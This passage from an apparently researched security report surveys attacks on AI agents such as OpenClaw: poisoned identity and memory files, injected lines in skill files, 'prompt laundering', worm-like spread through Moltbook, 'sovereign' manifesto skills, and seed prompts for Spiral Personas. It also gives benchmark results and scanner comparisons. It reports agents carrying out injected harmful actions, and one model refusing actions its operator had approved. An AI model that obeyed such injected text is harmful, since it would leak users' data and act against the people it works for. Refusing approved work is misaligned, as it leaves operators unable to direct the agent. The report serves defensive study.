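| Malicious skill | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 |

Even with clean files, the agents took the harmful action 10.0% to 36.7% of the time when the request came. Poisoning the identity files raised that rate by 59 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Opus 4.6. Opus was the most resistant model in every condition, but the poisoned files still more than tripled its rate.

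The identity files are harder to check than the memory file. A careful agent could look at Stripe's records and find that a memory note about the owner always refunding customers on Fridays is false. But if an identity file contains the wrong backup address, the agent has no outside record of the owner's preference to check it against.

Opus 4.6, the strongest model, was also more likely to act on a false fact if it was stored in a file. It did so 80% of the time when the researchers had planted the fact in MEMORY.md beforehand, and 40% of the time when they introduced it earlier in the same conversation. For GPT-5.4, the figures were nearly equal, at 85% and 83%.

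### Why the two phases do not multiply

An attack on persistent state succeeds when the agent writes the poison and later acts on it. If the second rate applies to every successful write, then

full attack success = (share of injections written) × (share acted on once written)

Wang and colleagues measured both shares for the identity files, so the product of the two can be compared with the success rate of the full attack. All figures are percentages.

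| Model | Injection written | Acted on, poison already in place | Product | Full attack, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4 | 60.8 | 39.8 | 33.1 |

The product is slightly too low for Sonnet 4.5 and about ten points too high for GPT-5.4. They can differ mainly because the second column comes from separate runs, in which the researchers put the poisoned text into the files themselves before the session began.

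The small gap for Sonnet may arise because an agent that refuses the injection can still do the harmful thing later, as the agents with clean files sometimes did. If Sonnet does so at its usual rate of 26.7%, the 10.8% of injections that fail add 2.9 points to the prediction, bringing it to 85.9%, close to the measured 85.4%. The gap is also well within the variation between runs.

For GPT-5.4, the same correction raises the prediction to 74.3%, further from the measured rate of 63.1%. Averaging over different cases cannot explain the gap either. Only 3.8% of GPT-5.4's injections failed, and even if all of those fell on cases where the agent would otherwise have acted, the full attack would still succeed 72.4% of the time.

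The remaining explanations are chance and the wording of the poisoned entry. The rate for the full attack had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across the five runs, so chance may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the full attack, GPT-5.4 had to write the entry itself. It may have shortened the text, softened it or added a caution, and any of these would make a later session less likely to act on it. The researchers' own version had no such changes. Opus 4.6 shows a similar gap, but it refused a third of the injections, so uneven results across cases could explain more of its gap.

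Testers therefore need to run the full sequence. If they start with poisoned files and measure only the trigger phase, they will overstate the risk from some models, even after multiplying the result by the injection rate.

### Defences made of more text

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack rates. Each defence added text for the agent to read.

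Safety principles in AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems, lowered the success rate of identity attacks from 85.4% to 49.2%. Adding facts to MEMORY.md, for example that refunds are irreversible, lowered it to 36.2%. The best defence, a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any consequential action, lowered it to 9.2%. The agent checks whether the action follows from a clear instruction by the owner or only from stored notes, whether anyone can undo it, and whether words such as "routine" obscure what it does.

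Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the point at which each defence applies. The principles and facts compete with the poisoned text in the same context window, whereas the checklist makes the agent examine an action just before taking it. But the agent has to load the checklist at the start of the session. When the researchers installed it but let the agent decide when to use it, identity attacks still succeeded 76.2% of the time. Even with the checklist loaded, malicious skills succeeded 63.8% of the time because their scripts can run without the model reading them.

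The 9.2% figure is probably optimistic. The same team wrote the attacks and the checklist, which warns against stored notes and soft labels, and many of the attacks relied on these. The test was static, meaning it replayed a fixed list of attacks, whereas an attacker who had read the checklist could look for wording that passes it. The study also does not report how the checklist affected legitimate work. Asking for confirmation counted as a successful defence, so an agent that asked about everything would have had a perfect score.

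### Locking the files

The researchers also tried to protect the files directly. In AGENTS.md, they instructed the agent to show the user any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing it. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that the agents wrote to their memory and identity files fell from 87.0% to 5.0%.

To test whether the protection also blocked legitimate updates, they used a matched benign set of requests shaped like the attacks, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. The agents wrote all of these updates without protection, but with it they wrote only 13.2% on Sonnet 4.5, 10.0% on Opus 4.6 and less than 1% on the other two models. Sonnet still wrote 16.8% of the malicious changes, slightly more than its share of the legitimate ones. The instruction made the agents write less but did not make them better at telling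 legitimate changes from malicious ones.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such agents face a trade-off between learning and safety, because the files that let an agent adapt are also the ones an attacker wants to change. The trade-off is real, but the test probably exaggerates it. The agents were instructed to propose a change and wait, and the measure counted only the changes they wrote. A legitimate update awaiting the owner's approval was therefore scored the same as a blocked one. In everyday use, the owner would approve the update, which would take a few seconds.

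Asking the owner also leaves them to judge whether a new backup address or a link to a shared constitution is safe, perhaps many times a day, and they may start approving everything. Ash's owner might well have approved the link, since the constitution was harmless when Ash saved it. Approval works best when the owner sees the exact text of the change and the agent cannot adopt rules from documents that somebody else can edit.

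The protection was also only a request in a file that the agent can edit. An operator could enforce it by making the files read-only to the agent and having a separate program write each change that the owner approves. The model could then no longer choose to edit the files itself, but the owner would still have to make the same decisions about which changes to approve. Wang and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

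### An attacker who cannot speak as the owner

In the April study, the injections arrived as messages on Telegram, which the owner uses to give the agent orders. In October, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) objected in *AutoRedClaw* that this makes the attacker too powerful, since an agent has little reason to refuse when its own user asks it to edit a file. The high injection rates in the April study may therefore reflect obedience to owners more than weak resistance to strangers.

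In Li and colleagues' tests, the attacker can only place text in web pages and files that the agent reads while working on another task for the user. A language model generates each test, including an ordinary task, the hostile text and working copies of the websites involved. The researchers built a benchmark of 330 cases from these tests, with separate sets for poisoning a file and for acting on a file that is already poisoned. Each set has 30 cases per file. The table shows the results for OpenClaw, averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

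| File | Outside text got the agent to write to it (%) | Agent acted on it when poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 65.6 | 77.8 |
| MEMORY.md | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| USER.md | 65.6 | 56.7 |
| SOUL.md | 71.1 | 56.7 |

On average, SOUL.md was the easiest file to poison, and AGENTS.md had the most influence once poisoned. Li and colleagues think this is because agents treat SOUL.md as less sensitive and give more authority to AGENTS.md. Models differed widely, however. GPT-5.4 acted on a poisoned SOUL.md 20% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80% of the time.

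These rates cover only attacks that worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the table omits because Li and colleagues used it to select the cases. Before this selection, about 20% of the generated attempts to poison a file succeeded and passed the other checks, as did 46% of the attempts to exploit a poisoned file. A real attacker can also discard attempts that fail, so the higher rates in the table are a fair guide to a prepared attacker, and the lower rates before selection to a careless one.

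The results also weaken the view that the problem is inherent to agents that learn. With Sonnet 4.5 as the model, outside text poisoned OpenClaw's files and skills in 62.0% of cases. The figure was 18.7% for ZeroClaw, a similar agent built with more attention to security, which completed 75.3% of users' tasks to OpenClaw's 76.0%. When the files were already poisoned, ZeroClaw acted on them 30.0% of the time and OpenClaw 69.3%, but ZeroClaw also completed fewer tasks, 64.0% against 81.3%. A third agent, SeClaw, cut successful poisoning to 6.0% but completed only half of the tasks. Since the model was the same each time, the software around it made the difference. Li and colleagues did not test whether ZeroClaw fails to record legitimate preferences, the side effect that Wang and colleagues measured.

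Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, so the exact rates are out of date.

### Poison that the agent copies for itself

Some attacks get into an agent's memory without asking it to change anything. IronCore Labs, a security company, emailed hostile instructions to an OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.4. The agent recognised many of them as attacks and did not carry them out, but it still recorded parts of them in its daily memory files, sometimes word for word. The company calls this "prompt laundering" because text from a suspicious email becomes part of the agent's own notes.

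Bau Lab, which hosted several of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, explains in *OpenClaw AI Agents* that an agent periodically reviews its daily notes and moves the important points into MEMORY.md, one of the main files. OpenClaw can also load recent daily notes at the start of a new session. Text from a rejected email may then appear in a later session's memory with nothing to indicate where it came from.

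*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 60 benchmark tasks that exploit this kind of storage, which has no integrity check. In one type, a document contains short lines that look like settings, such as an instruction to include secrets in the output. The agent treats them as information and saves a summary. When the user later asks for a review of the configuration, the saved note makes the agent more likely to show passwords in full. An agent can also cause harm during legitimate work, if a user asks it to save the key findings from a configuration file and it copies the passwords into its notes.

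An approval rule for memory could stop both, but only if it covers summaries and daily notes, and owners would soon tire of approving every one. A less burdensome precaution is for the software to record where each note came from, so that a later session can treat text from a stranger's email as coming from a stranger.

### From a Moltbook post to a standing order

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. According to Shapira and colleagues, it had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch. Agents from their laboratory used it too. An agent that reads other agents' posts there is reading text from strangers.

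The danger comes from combining Moltbook with the heartbeat. An owner might add a line to HEARTBEAT.md telling the agent to check Moltbook for news. Every half hour the agent would read new posts, and one of them might present a new step as good practice for all agents. If the agent adds that step to HEARTBEAT.md, the software will load it at every later check and prompt the agent to follow it, even if the post disappears from Moltbook. If the step includes posting the same advice, the injection can spread to other agents.

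Researchers have shown parts of this route separately. The benchmark by Li and colleagues includes tasks in which an agent reads a community forum. They also cite ClawWorm, an attack in which messages lead OpenClaw agents to write malicious instructions into their own AGENTS.md and pass them on to other agents. In the twelfth case of *Agents of Chaos*, the agent refused to publish a fake update meant to spread through a simulated version of Moltbook. Heartbeats often failed to run during that study, and its agents rarely used them to act on their own. None of these studies measures how often the whole route succeeds. That rate would depend on how many agents read Moltbook unattended and are allowed to write to the files that control their schedule.

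### What OpenClaw has changed

The clearest example of a flaw in OpenClaw's own code concerned its settings. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an advisory in a public database of software flaws, the program kept a handwritten list of settings that the model was not allowed to change. Developers added new settings without putting them all on the list, so an injected instruction could lead the model to make lasting changes to how the agent ran commands or forwarded passwords. A list of settings the model may change would have been safer, because any setting missing from it would stay locked.

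OpenClaw 2.0, the first major version since OpenAI hired Steinberger, brought broader changes. SiliconANGLE reported that it controls who can trigger the agent, what the agent can access and where it can send credentials. TechSpot reported that it also restricts file access to the workspace, hides passwords from the model, and cancels a one-time approval if an automated task changes its behaviour. Sandboxing remains off by default.

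These changes limit what a hijacked agent can reach, but restricting file access does not protect the agent's own rules, because SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and the other files are inside the workspace. Cancelling approvals could catch a poisoned schedule if the new instruction changes what the task does.

*ZoneClaw* (October 2026) proposes dividing an agent's memory into zones to contain persistent attacks. Until OpenClaw includes something similar, owners can keep a dated copy of the workspace files outside the agent's reach and regularly compare it with the current files. They should also read any document the files link to, because Ash's orders came from a linked document.

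## Malicious lines in skill files

Unlike an OpenClaw agent's identity and memory files, which originally come from its owner, a skill file usually comes from a stranger. The owner installs it on purpose, so the attacker can skip the injection phase.

### How an agent loads a skill

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header giving the skill's name and a description of when to use it, and the rest is instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run and documents for it to consult. Anthropic introduced the format for Claude, and other major agents now use it.

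An agent may have dozens of skills, and reading them all would fill much of its context window. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software instead puts only each skill's name, location and description into the system prompt at the start of a session. When a request seems to match a description, the model opens the full SKILL.md and runs any scripts its instructions call for.

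An attacker can therefore put malicious lines in a skill's description, its instructions or its scripts. The description reaches the model in every session, as part of its highest-priority text, even if the agent never uses the skill. The instructions reach the model only after it has chosen the skill, but it then reads them as directions for the job. A script can run without the model reading it, with the agent's own access to files, passwords and email.

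Anyone can publish a skill. *SkillSieve* (2026) counted 49,592 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, under roughly 16,800 publisher names. A few months later, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 64,000 on ClawHub and more than 1.6 million on another marketplace, SkillsMP. Users seldom read skills closely, and some skills are very long. The presentation-making skill that Schmotz and colleagues tested has 253,002 characters, about the length of a short novel.

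### Instructions inside instructions

Many defences against prompt injection assume that outside text, such as an email, does not normally give orders to the reader's assistant. They mark outside text as data, train the model to ignore any instruction in a tool result, or scan incoming documents for sentences that look like commands. A skill file is made up of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, so a defence has to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones, and detecting an instruction is not enough.

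Schmotz and colleagues added a line to the presentation skill's design principles telling the agent to back up every edited file to a central server. This is good practice in a company that runs such a server, but anywhere else it sends the user's documents to a stranger. The wording is the same in both cases, so a model can tell them apart only if it knows what the operator has approved. Schmotz and colleagues call such lines contextual injections, and they call a line obvious if no operator could want it, such as a "data security" procedure that encrypts the user's files and sends the password to the attacker.

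Ranking the sources by authority doesn't solve the problem either. A skill has some of the user's authority because the user installed it, but a third party wrote it. A model that ranks skills low will ignore the directions the user installed them for, and one that ranks them high will also obey the backup line.

### What Skill-Inject measured

Schmotz and colleagues built a benchmark, Skill-Inject, from 23 skills for work such as editing documents, machine learning and payments. They wrote 30 obvious and 41 contextual injections and combined them with ordinary tasks to make 202 pairs, 76 obvious and 126 contextual. In each test, an agent ran in an isolated container with the poisoned skill installed and received a normal request. A separate model then examined the output and the record of commands to judge whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether it had carried out the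 injected line.

For the contextual injections, the researchers also varied the operator's policy, a rule added to the agent's standing instructions. One condition had no policy. A warning policy made the action a violation, for example by forbidding transfers to unapproved destinations. A permitting policy approved it, for example by naming the backup server as authorised.

In the paper's main text, agents without a policy carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the contextual injections. The appendix table gives 8.6% and 67.6% for the same two models. The paper does not explain the difference, but some outside evidence supports the lower figures. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues ran 139 of the contextual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured 36.0% (*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, 2026). For that model, the appendix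 gives 32.4% and the main text gives 52%. The table below uses the appendix figures and shows how often each agent carried out the injected line, in per cent.

| Model | No policy | Warning policy | Permitting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.9 |
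| GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The makers of all these models have since released newer ones, so the rates do not describe current agents. Two patterns are still useful to testers. A warning in the system prompt lowered the rate for every model in the table but seldom brought it near zero, and models of similar age and capability differed by tens of percentage points.

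### Why the test needs a permitting policy

Under the permitting policy, carrying out the line is the correct behaviour. With only the warning condition, a model that ignored every unusual line in a skill would score perfectly, even though it would also ignore instructions its operator wanted. An ideal agent would carry out the line 0% of the time with the warning and 100% of the time with the permission, so the gap between the two rates shows how well a model uses what the operator has told it.

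Opus 4.5 looks very safe under the warning policy, which forbade the injected actions, carrying out 7.2% of them. It carried out even fewer, 1.4%, when the policy permitted them, because it treated the operator's policy as part of the attack. One response described the approval of the backup server as an attempted system prompt injection, because the policy and the suspicious line in the skill named the same unknown address. That inference would be sound if an attacker could write to both places. But the operator had put the policy in the usual place, and was left with no way to authorise a backup. Schmotz and colleagues tried several other ways of presenting the policy, and none reliably helped.

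Opus still finished 87.0% of the users' tasks, so it was not refusing work in general. GPT-4 had the lowest attack rate of all the models tested, but Schmotz and colleagues attribute much of this to its short context window. Many skill files did not fit, so the model missed the injected line along with the instructions it needed for the task. A low attack rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much legitimate work the agent did.

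The same problem appeared when models screened skills before installation. Opus 4.5 did well at first, recommending 97.1% of clean skills and 4.4% of injected ones. But when it also received a policy approving the injected action, it still recommended none of the skills. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini accepted 67.6% of the approved skills, but also 35.3% of the unapproved injected ones.

### Repeated attempts, position, scripts and descriptions

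The obvious injections are unacceptable under any policy, so the agent fails whenever one succeeds. In a single run, they succeeded 15.9% of the time on Opus 4.5, 42.7% on GPT-5.2-Codex and 62.2% on Gemini 3 Flash.

Schmotz and colleagues then placed each obvious injection at five positions in the same skill file and counted it as successful if any of the five worked. The rate rose to 61.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex and only to 19.4% for Opus. Had the attempts been independent, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 would have given about 94% and 58%. The gap suggests that each model nearly always refused some of the injections, and that Opus did so for a large set of them. When the researchers also varied the skill and the user's task, the rate was 72.2% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 16.7% for Opus. These measurements used different subsets of the injections and different judges, so small differences between them are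 not meaningful.

The line's position in the file accounted for most of the variation in results, while switching between four user tasks made no statistically significant difference. A tester who tries a malicious line in only one place will therefore understate the risk. File length was a poorer guide to vulnerability. The two longest skills were the most vulnerable, but another, with about 87,000 characters, resisted every injection. The skills also received different injections, which makes them hard to compare.

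Injections succeed more often when the attacker can also add a script. Contextual injections that pointed to a script succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the same kind of instruction written out in SKILL.md. For obvious injections, the figures were 62.8% and 53.7%. The paper's text reports an average gain of more than 30 points, which its table does not support. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it.

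The description field also helps the attacker. When Schmotz and colleagues let the attacker add one sentence to it, on top of the line in the body, the average attack success rate across three models rose from 38.7% to 52.8%, a gain of 14.1 points. The paper's text again disagrees with its table, giving an overall gain of 10.6 points, and this report uses the table's figures. The gain was 17.6 points even when the operator's policy warned against the action. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the description establishes the action as a normal part of the skill before the model considers the warning. Anyone reviewing a skill should start with the description, because it is the one part the agent will certainly read.

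### Cleaning the skill before the agent reads it

In June 2026, Fujinuma and colleagues at Patronus AI and NVIDIA used the contextual part of Skill-Inject to test defences for command-line agents. They started with the easiest defence, adding text to the system prompt. A general security policy of 48 rules lowered the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36.0% to 26.6%. A warning that described the exact attack being tested, which no real operator could write in advance, lowered it only to 23.0%.

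They then put a second model, a guardian, between the agent and its skills. When the agent requested a skill, one version of the guardian passed it on with the suspicious parts removed, and the attack rate fell to 12.9%. The other version rewrote all the skills before the session began, and the rate fell to 7.2%. The agent finished at least as many of the users' tasks as before. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, the two guardians cut the attack rate from 52.5% to 2.9% and 5.0%, but the share of tasks completed fell by four to seven points.

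A guardian never has to act on the skill, which may be why its judgments are better than the agent's. But it lacks information about the user's task and which servers the operator trusts, so it cannot reliably determine whether a backup line is legitimate. Rewriting also has drawbacks. The advance version merged all 150 supporting documents into the main files, and the presentation skill lost about half its content.

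The guardians did less well against reworded attacks. The researchers used an automated search to find ways to present the same malicious instruction as a normal part of a skill, and added Spanish and Japanese translations. On 43 tests chosen because the search did well on them, at least one version of the attack worked on 81.4% without a guardian, up from 55.8% for the original wording. The rate was 18.6% with the guardian that filters on request and 39.5% with the one that rewrites in advance. The researchers ran the search only against an undefended agent, so an attacker who could test wordings against the guardian would probably do better.

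A guard can also watch what the agent does after it has loaded a skill. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) presents SkillSonar, a guard that is itself a skill. Before a sensitive action, it has the agent check whether the action belongs to the user's task, then go ahead, narrow the action or ask the user. With the model GLM-5, it cut successful attacks from 48.2% to 10.4%, and from 60.6% to 11.5% on kinds of attack not used in its development. The agent needs an explicit order to consult the guard before acting, because a general safety skill does not match any particular request. Wang and colleagues' checklist for OpenClaw had the same weakness.

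### Attacks that fail because the agent skips a line

Yang, Fu and colleagues found in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (August 2026) that when an attack failed, the model had rarely noticed it. They took 471 Linux commands from a public library of real attack techniques and had six language models write a harmless-sounding description for each, which gave 2,826 malicious skills. Each skill presented its command as a required step before any coding. They then asked two agents, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen Code running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, to build a small web app, with every action approved automatically.

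The researchers measured declared intent, counting an attack as successful if the agent said it would run the command or had done so. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code. There was independent evidence that a command had run in one of the 5,629 completed runs, which the researchers attributed to a 120-second limit and a restrictive test environment. The high figures therefore show how readily the agents accepted the step, and they are not comparable with those of Skill-Inject, where the judge checked for the action itself.

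The agents refused on safety grounds in 112 runs (1.99% of the total). The attack failed in another 731 runs for other reasons. Often the agent never mentioned the required step, or mentioned it but moved on to the web app without doing it. In 74 runs, Qwen Code skipped the step as irrelevant to the job. Skipping a line by chance gives little protection, because an attacker can move the line or make it look more relevant.

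The study also shows that relying on a single automated judge can be misleading. Three small language models judged every transcript and decided by majority. Individually, they put the success rate on Qwen Code at 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4%, and they agreed with each other no more often than chance. Many of the transcripts were ambiguous because the agent acknowledged the step and then turned to the coding without committing itself. One of the researchers labelled 180 disputed Qwen transcripts without seeing the votes, which led to an estimate of 70.9%, close to the majority's 71.6%. Newer models have since replaced both of the models tested.

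### Malicious skills on public marketplaces

Real attackers were using skills before most of these experiments appeared. On 5 February 2026, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) published the results of a scan by the security company Snyk, which covered 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh. The researchers confirmed 76 as malicious by reading them, and eight of those were still available on ClawHub when the results were published. The true number was higher, because they did not have time to read every flagged skill.

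The attackers mostly used three techniques. Some skills included instructions for the agent to install software from an outside site during setup. Others contained disguised commands that sent the user's data away. A smaller group included instructions to switch off security settings, with no evident benefit to the author. One publisher used a program to produce more than 40 near-identical skills. Some malicious skills had high download counts before they were removed, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate these counts.

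All 76 skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The text persuades the agent to accept code that a person would probably reject, and the code does the damage. Guo and colleagues reported almost no prompt injection in the 703 malicious skills they collected from ClawHub, probably because they define it differently. Of their skills, 86.3% include instructions to install a fake prerequisite. Snyk's definition of prompt injection covers such deceptive instructions, while Guo and colleagues mostly classify the skills by the malware they deliver. They also found that two accounts had published 81% of the collection and that about a third of it targeted cryptocurrency.

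Only 12 of the 703 tried to change the agent itself, but two of these, moltbookagent and publish-dist, are among the clearest public examples of a malicious manifesto. They tell the agent that it is an autonomous "sovereign" being. A script then rewrites the purpose stated in the agent's prompt so that it serves the skill's author, collects other agents' system prompts and spreads the project to them. Both were among the eight that Snyk found still available. Neither team reports whether any agent in use took on the new identity. A third skill installed a command that ran at the start of every later session, so the attacker kept control even if the user never opened the skill again.

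The largest campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc, spread password-stealing software through fake productivity tools on ClawHub in February. *SkillGate* (2026) cites a count of 1,184 malicious packages, roughly 20% of the skills listed at the time. That is far above the 1.9% Snyk confirmed, partly because the counts used different methods and the number of skills was changing daily. *SkillSieve* cites an audit of 2,857 skills in which ClawHavoc accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills found. The attacks have continued, and in November Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported a new count by the security company Acronis.

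### What scanners catch

Marketplaces and companies use scanners to check skills before anyone installs them. Static scanners apply fixed rules, such as looking for known malware or suspicious commands. Other scanners have a language model read the whole skill and judge its purpose. To compare them, Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. The malicious set combined the 703 real skills and 27 samples from scanners' own test suites with 3,214 that a model had generated. The researchers kept a generated skill only if a test run confirmed it was malicious. The table shows some of the results.

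| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught (%) | False alarms among 4,000 benign skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Security Scan | Fixed rules | 8.7 | 858 |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6 | 4 |
| Sentry | Fixed rules | 28.7 | 548 |
| Cisco | Fixed rules | 35.6 | 384 |
| SkillScan-Security | Fixed rules | 84.0 | 2,542 |
| Cisco | Rules and language model | 92.7 | 1,465 |
| Sentry | Rules and language model | 98.4 | 937 |

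Most static scanners missed most of the malicious skills. One caught 84.0% of them but also flagged well over half of the benign skills. Scanners that used a language model caught far more than most static scanners, but they did worse when the attack was only text. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99.2% of the attacks that used code and 74.8% of those that used instructions alone.

False alarms matter because most skills are harmless. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 200 are malicious. At the rates in the table, the full Sentry scanner would catch 197 of the malicious skills and also flag about 2,300 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Someone would have to read all of the roughly 2,500 flagged skills, and only about one in 13 would be malicious.

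The choice of test set can reverse the ranking of detection tools. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real skills because most of them delivered known kinds of malware, but it missed nearly every attack written in plain language. A company that tested only on the real skills would have thought it one of the best tools available.

In September, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSECURER*, tested whether a scanner that flags a malicious skill also identifies the injected line. They used 165 cases from Skill-Inject and 180 new ones. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner flagged only one of the 165 Skill-Inject cases, because that skill contained a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. With Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged all 165 but pointed to the injected line in only about 79%. Its other warnings concerned problems such as incomplete metadata, so a reviewer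 who followed them could fix the metadata and leave the attack in place.

The researchers' own scanner, SkillSecurer, located the injected line in all 345 cases. The test favoured it somewhat, because they had chosen Sonnet 5 as its model for scoring best on 165 of these cases, and had built the other 180 from skills that SkillSecurer had already cleared. NVIDIA's SkillSpector scored about 99% on both sets with the same model, so much of the accuracy is due to the model.

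Mecca and colleagues also ran SkillSecurer on 954 popular skills from skills.sh, and it flagged 17.6% of them. Three reviewers checked 100 of the findings and upheld 84 by majority. The upheld findings were weaknesses such as passing text from a web page straight to the command line, and the reviewers saw no deliberate attacks among them. This suggests that some of the false alarms in Guo and colleagues' test, which treated ClawHub's most downloaded skills as benign, pointed to real weaknesses.

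The researchers tested whether the weaknesses were exploitable by planting hostile text in the tickets, pull requests and web pages that five of the flagged skills read. The attack worked in 13 of 30 combinations of skill and model. It never worked on Sonnet 5 and worked once each on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The other 11 successes were on Kimi K3 and two DeepSeek models. These models were current in July 2026, and several now have successors. Some models described the text as suspicious and still followed its instructions. After SkillSecurer patched the skills, 3 of the 30 attacks still worked. In two of those, the patch had put a prohibition in the troubleshooting section, which the agent never reached during normal work.

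Scanners usually check one skill at a time. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can divide a harmful goal among several skills that each pass the check.

### Skills that pass the check and change later

Attackers have already got past marketplace scanners. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reported that in June the security company AIR built a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. In late November, AIR described a real campaign, TrojanPony, in which an attacker had published "improved" copies of popular coding skills since July. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, a Chinese news report, the copies kept the functions of the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them. They also installed a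 program that steals passwords from Windows computers. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported that 487 public code repositories still carried the malware, most of them copies of the attacker's own. One of the malicious skills was listed on skills.sh as having passed three separate security audits.

A skill can also be clean when checked and turn malicious afterwards. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of such skills had 1.7 million downloads.

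Some skills can change without a new release. Moltbook's skill told agents to check the site regularly for a newer version and replace their copy of its instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues pointed out that this let whoever ran Moltbook give new orders to the agents of all its users, then about 1.5 million. Ash's shared constitution had the same flaw.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to make skills self-contained and to leave updates to the marketplace. They also recommend that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has read it. A company can go further by keeping its own copy of each approved skill, including the scripts, and letting agents load only those copies. A new version then has no effect until someone has compared it with the old one.

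## Manifestos and seed prompts that users paste into chatbots

A poisoned skill works because its user does not know about the malicious line. Since 2025, some chatbot users have also been sharing texts that they paste in on purpose, to bring out a particular character in the model. The best-known account of them is Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025.

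Lopez investigated reports of people who had become delusional while talking to chatbots. She read hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases by hand. The users typically said that they had "awakened" a being inside ChatGPT, which claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. Many users posted so much of their persona's writing that almost everything on their accounts came from the chatbot.

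She guessed, with little confidence, that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 cases in total. ChatGPT had about 800 million users, so this would be one case for every 80,000 to 400,000 users. The guess depends on how many of those affected post in public. One commenter pointed out that most people write little or nothing online and thought a million cases plausible.

### Seeds, spores and manifestos

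Lopez uses "seed" for a short prompt meant to bring out a Spiral Persona in a new chat. Most of the seeds she saw describe or evoke the character, often in odd pseudocode, and work somewhat like a jailbreak. She uses "spore" for stored information about one specific persona, which lets a user restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Most users keep their spores private, but some publish them.

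Lopez uses "manifesto" for the long treatises that the personas write and users post online. Many include a statement that they are meant to get into the training data of future models. They mostly set out a creed, though a model that reads one may imitate it. Spores are closer to manifestos in the sense of documents that instruct a model, because they tell it who it is.

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and got the right sort of persona about half the time. She did not report how many she tried, judged the results by general feel, and had no other text for comparison. If she tried four and two worked, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Some seeds did work on a newer model than the one behind most of her cases, but the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the seed.

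### The spring of 2025

Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025, a small number over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. In May users introduced their chatbot personas on Reddit, and in June they started projects with them, such as websites, forums and collections of seed prompts. By July some accounts posted almost only text written by the chatbot.

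Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's most widely used model at the time. Lopez thinks other models can keep a Spiral Persona going but that only GPT-4o produced one unprompted. GPT-4o's large share of the cases is partly due to its popularity. By an estimate she cites, it answered about 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have accounted for most of the cases even if it were no more susceptible than the others.

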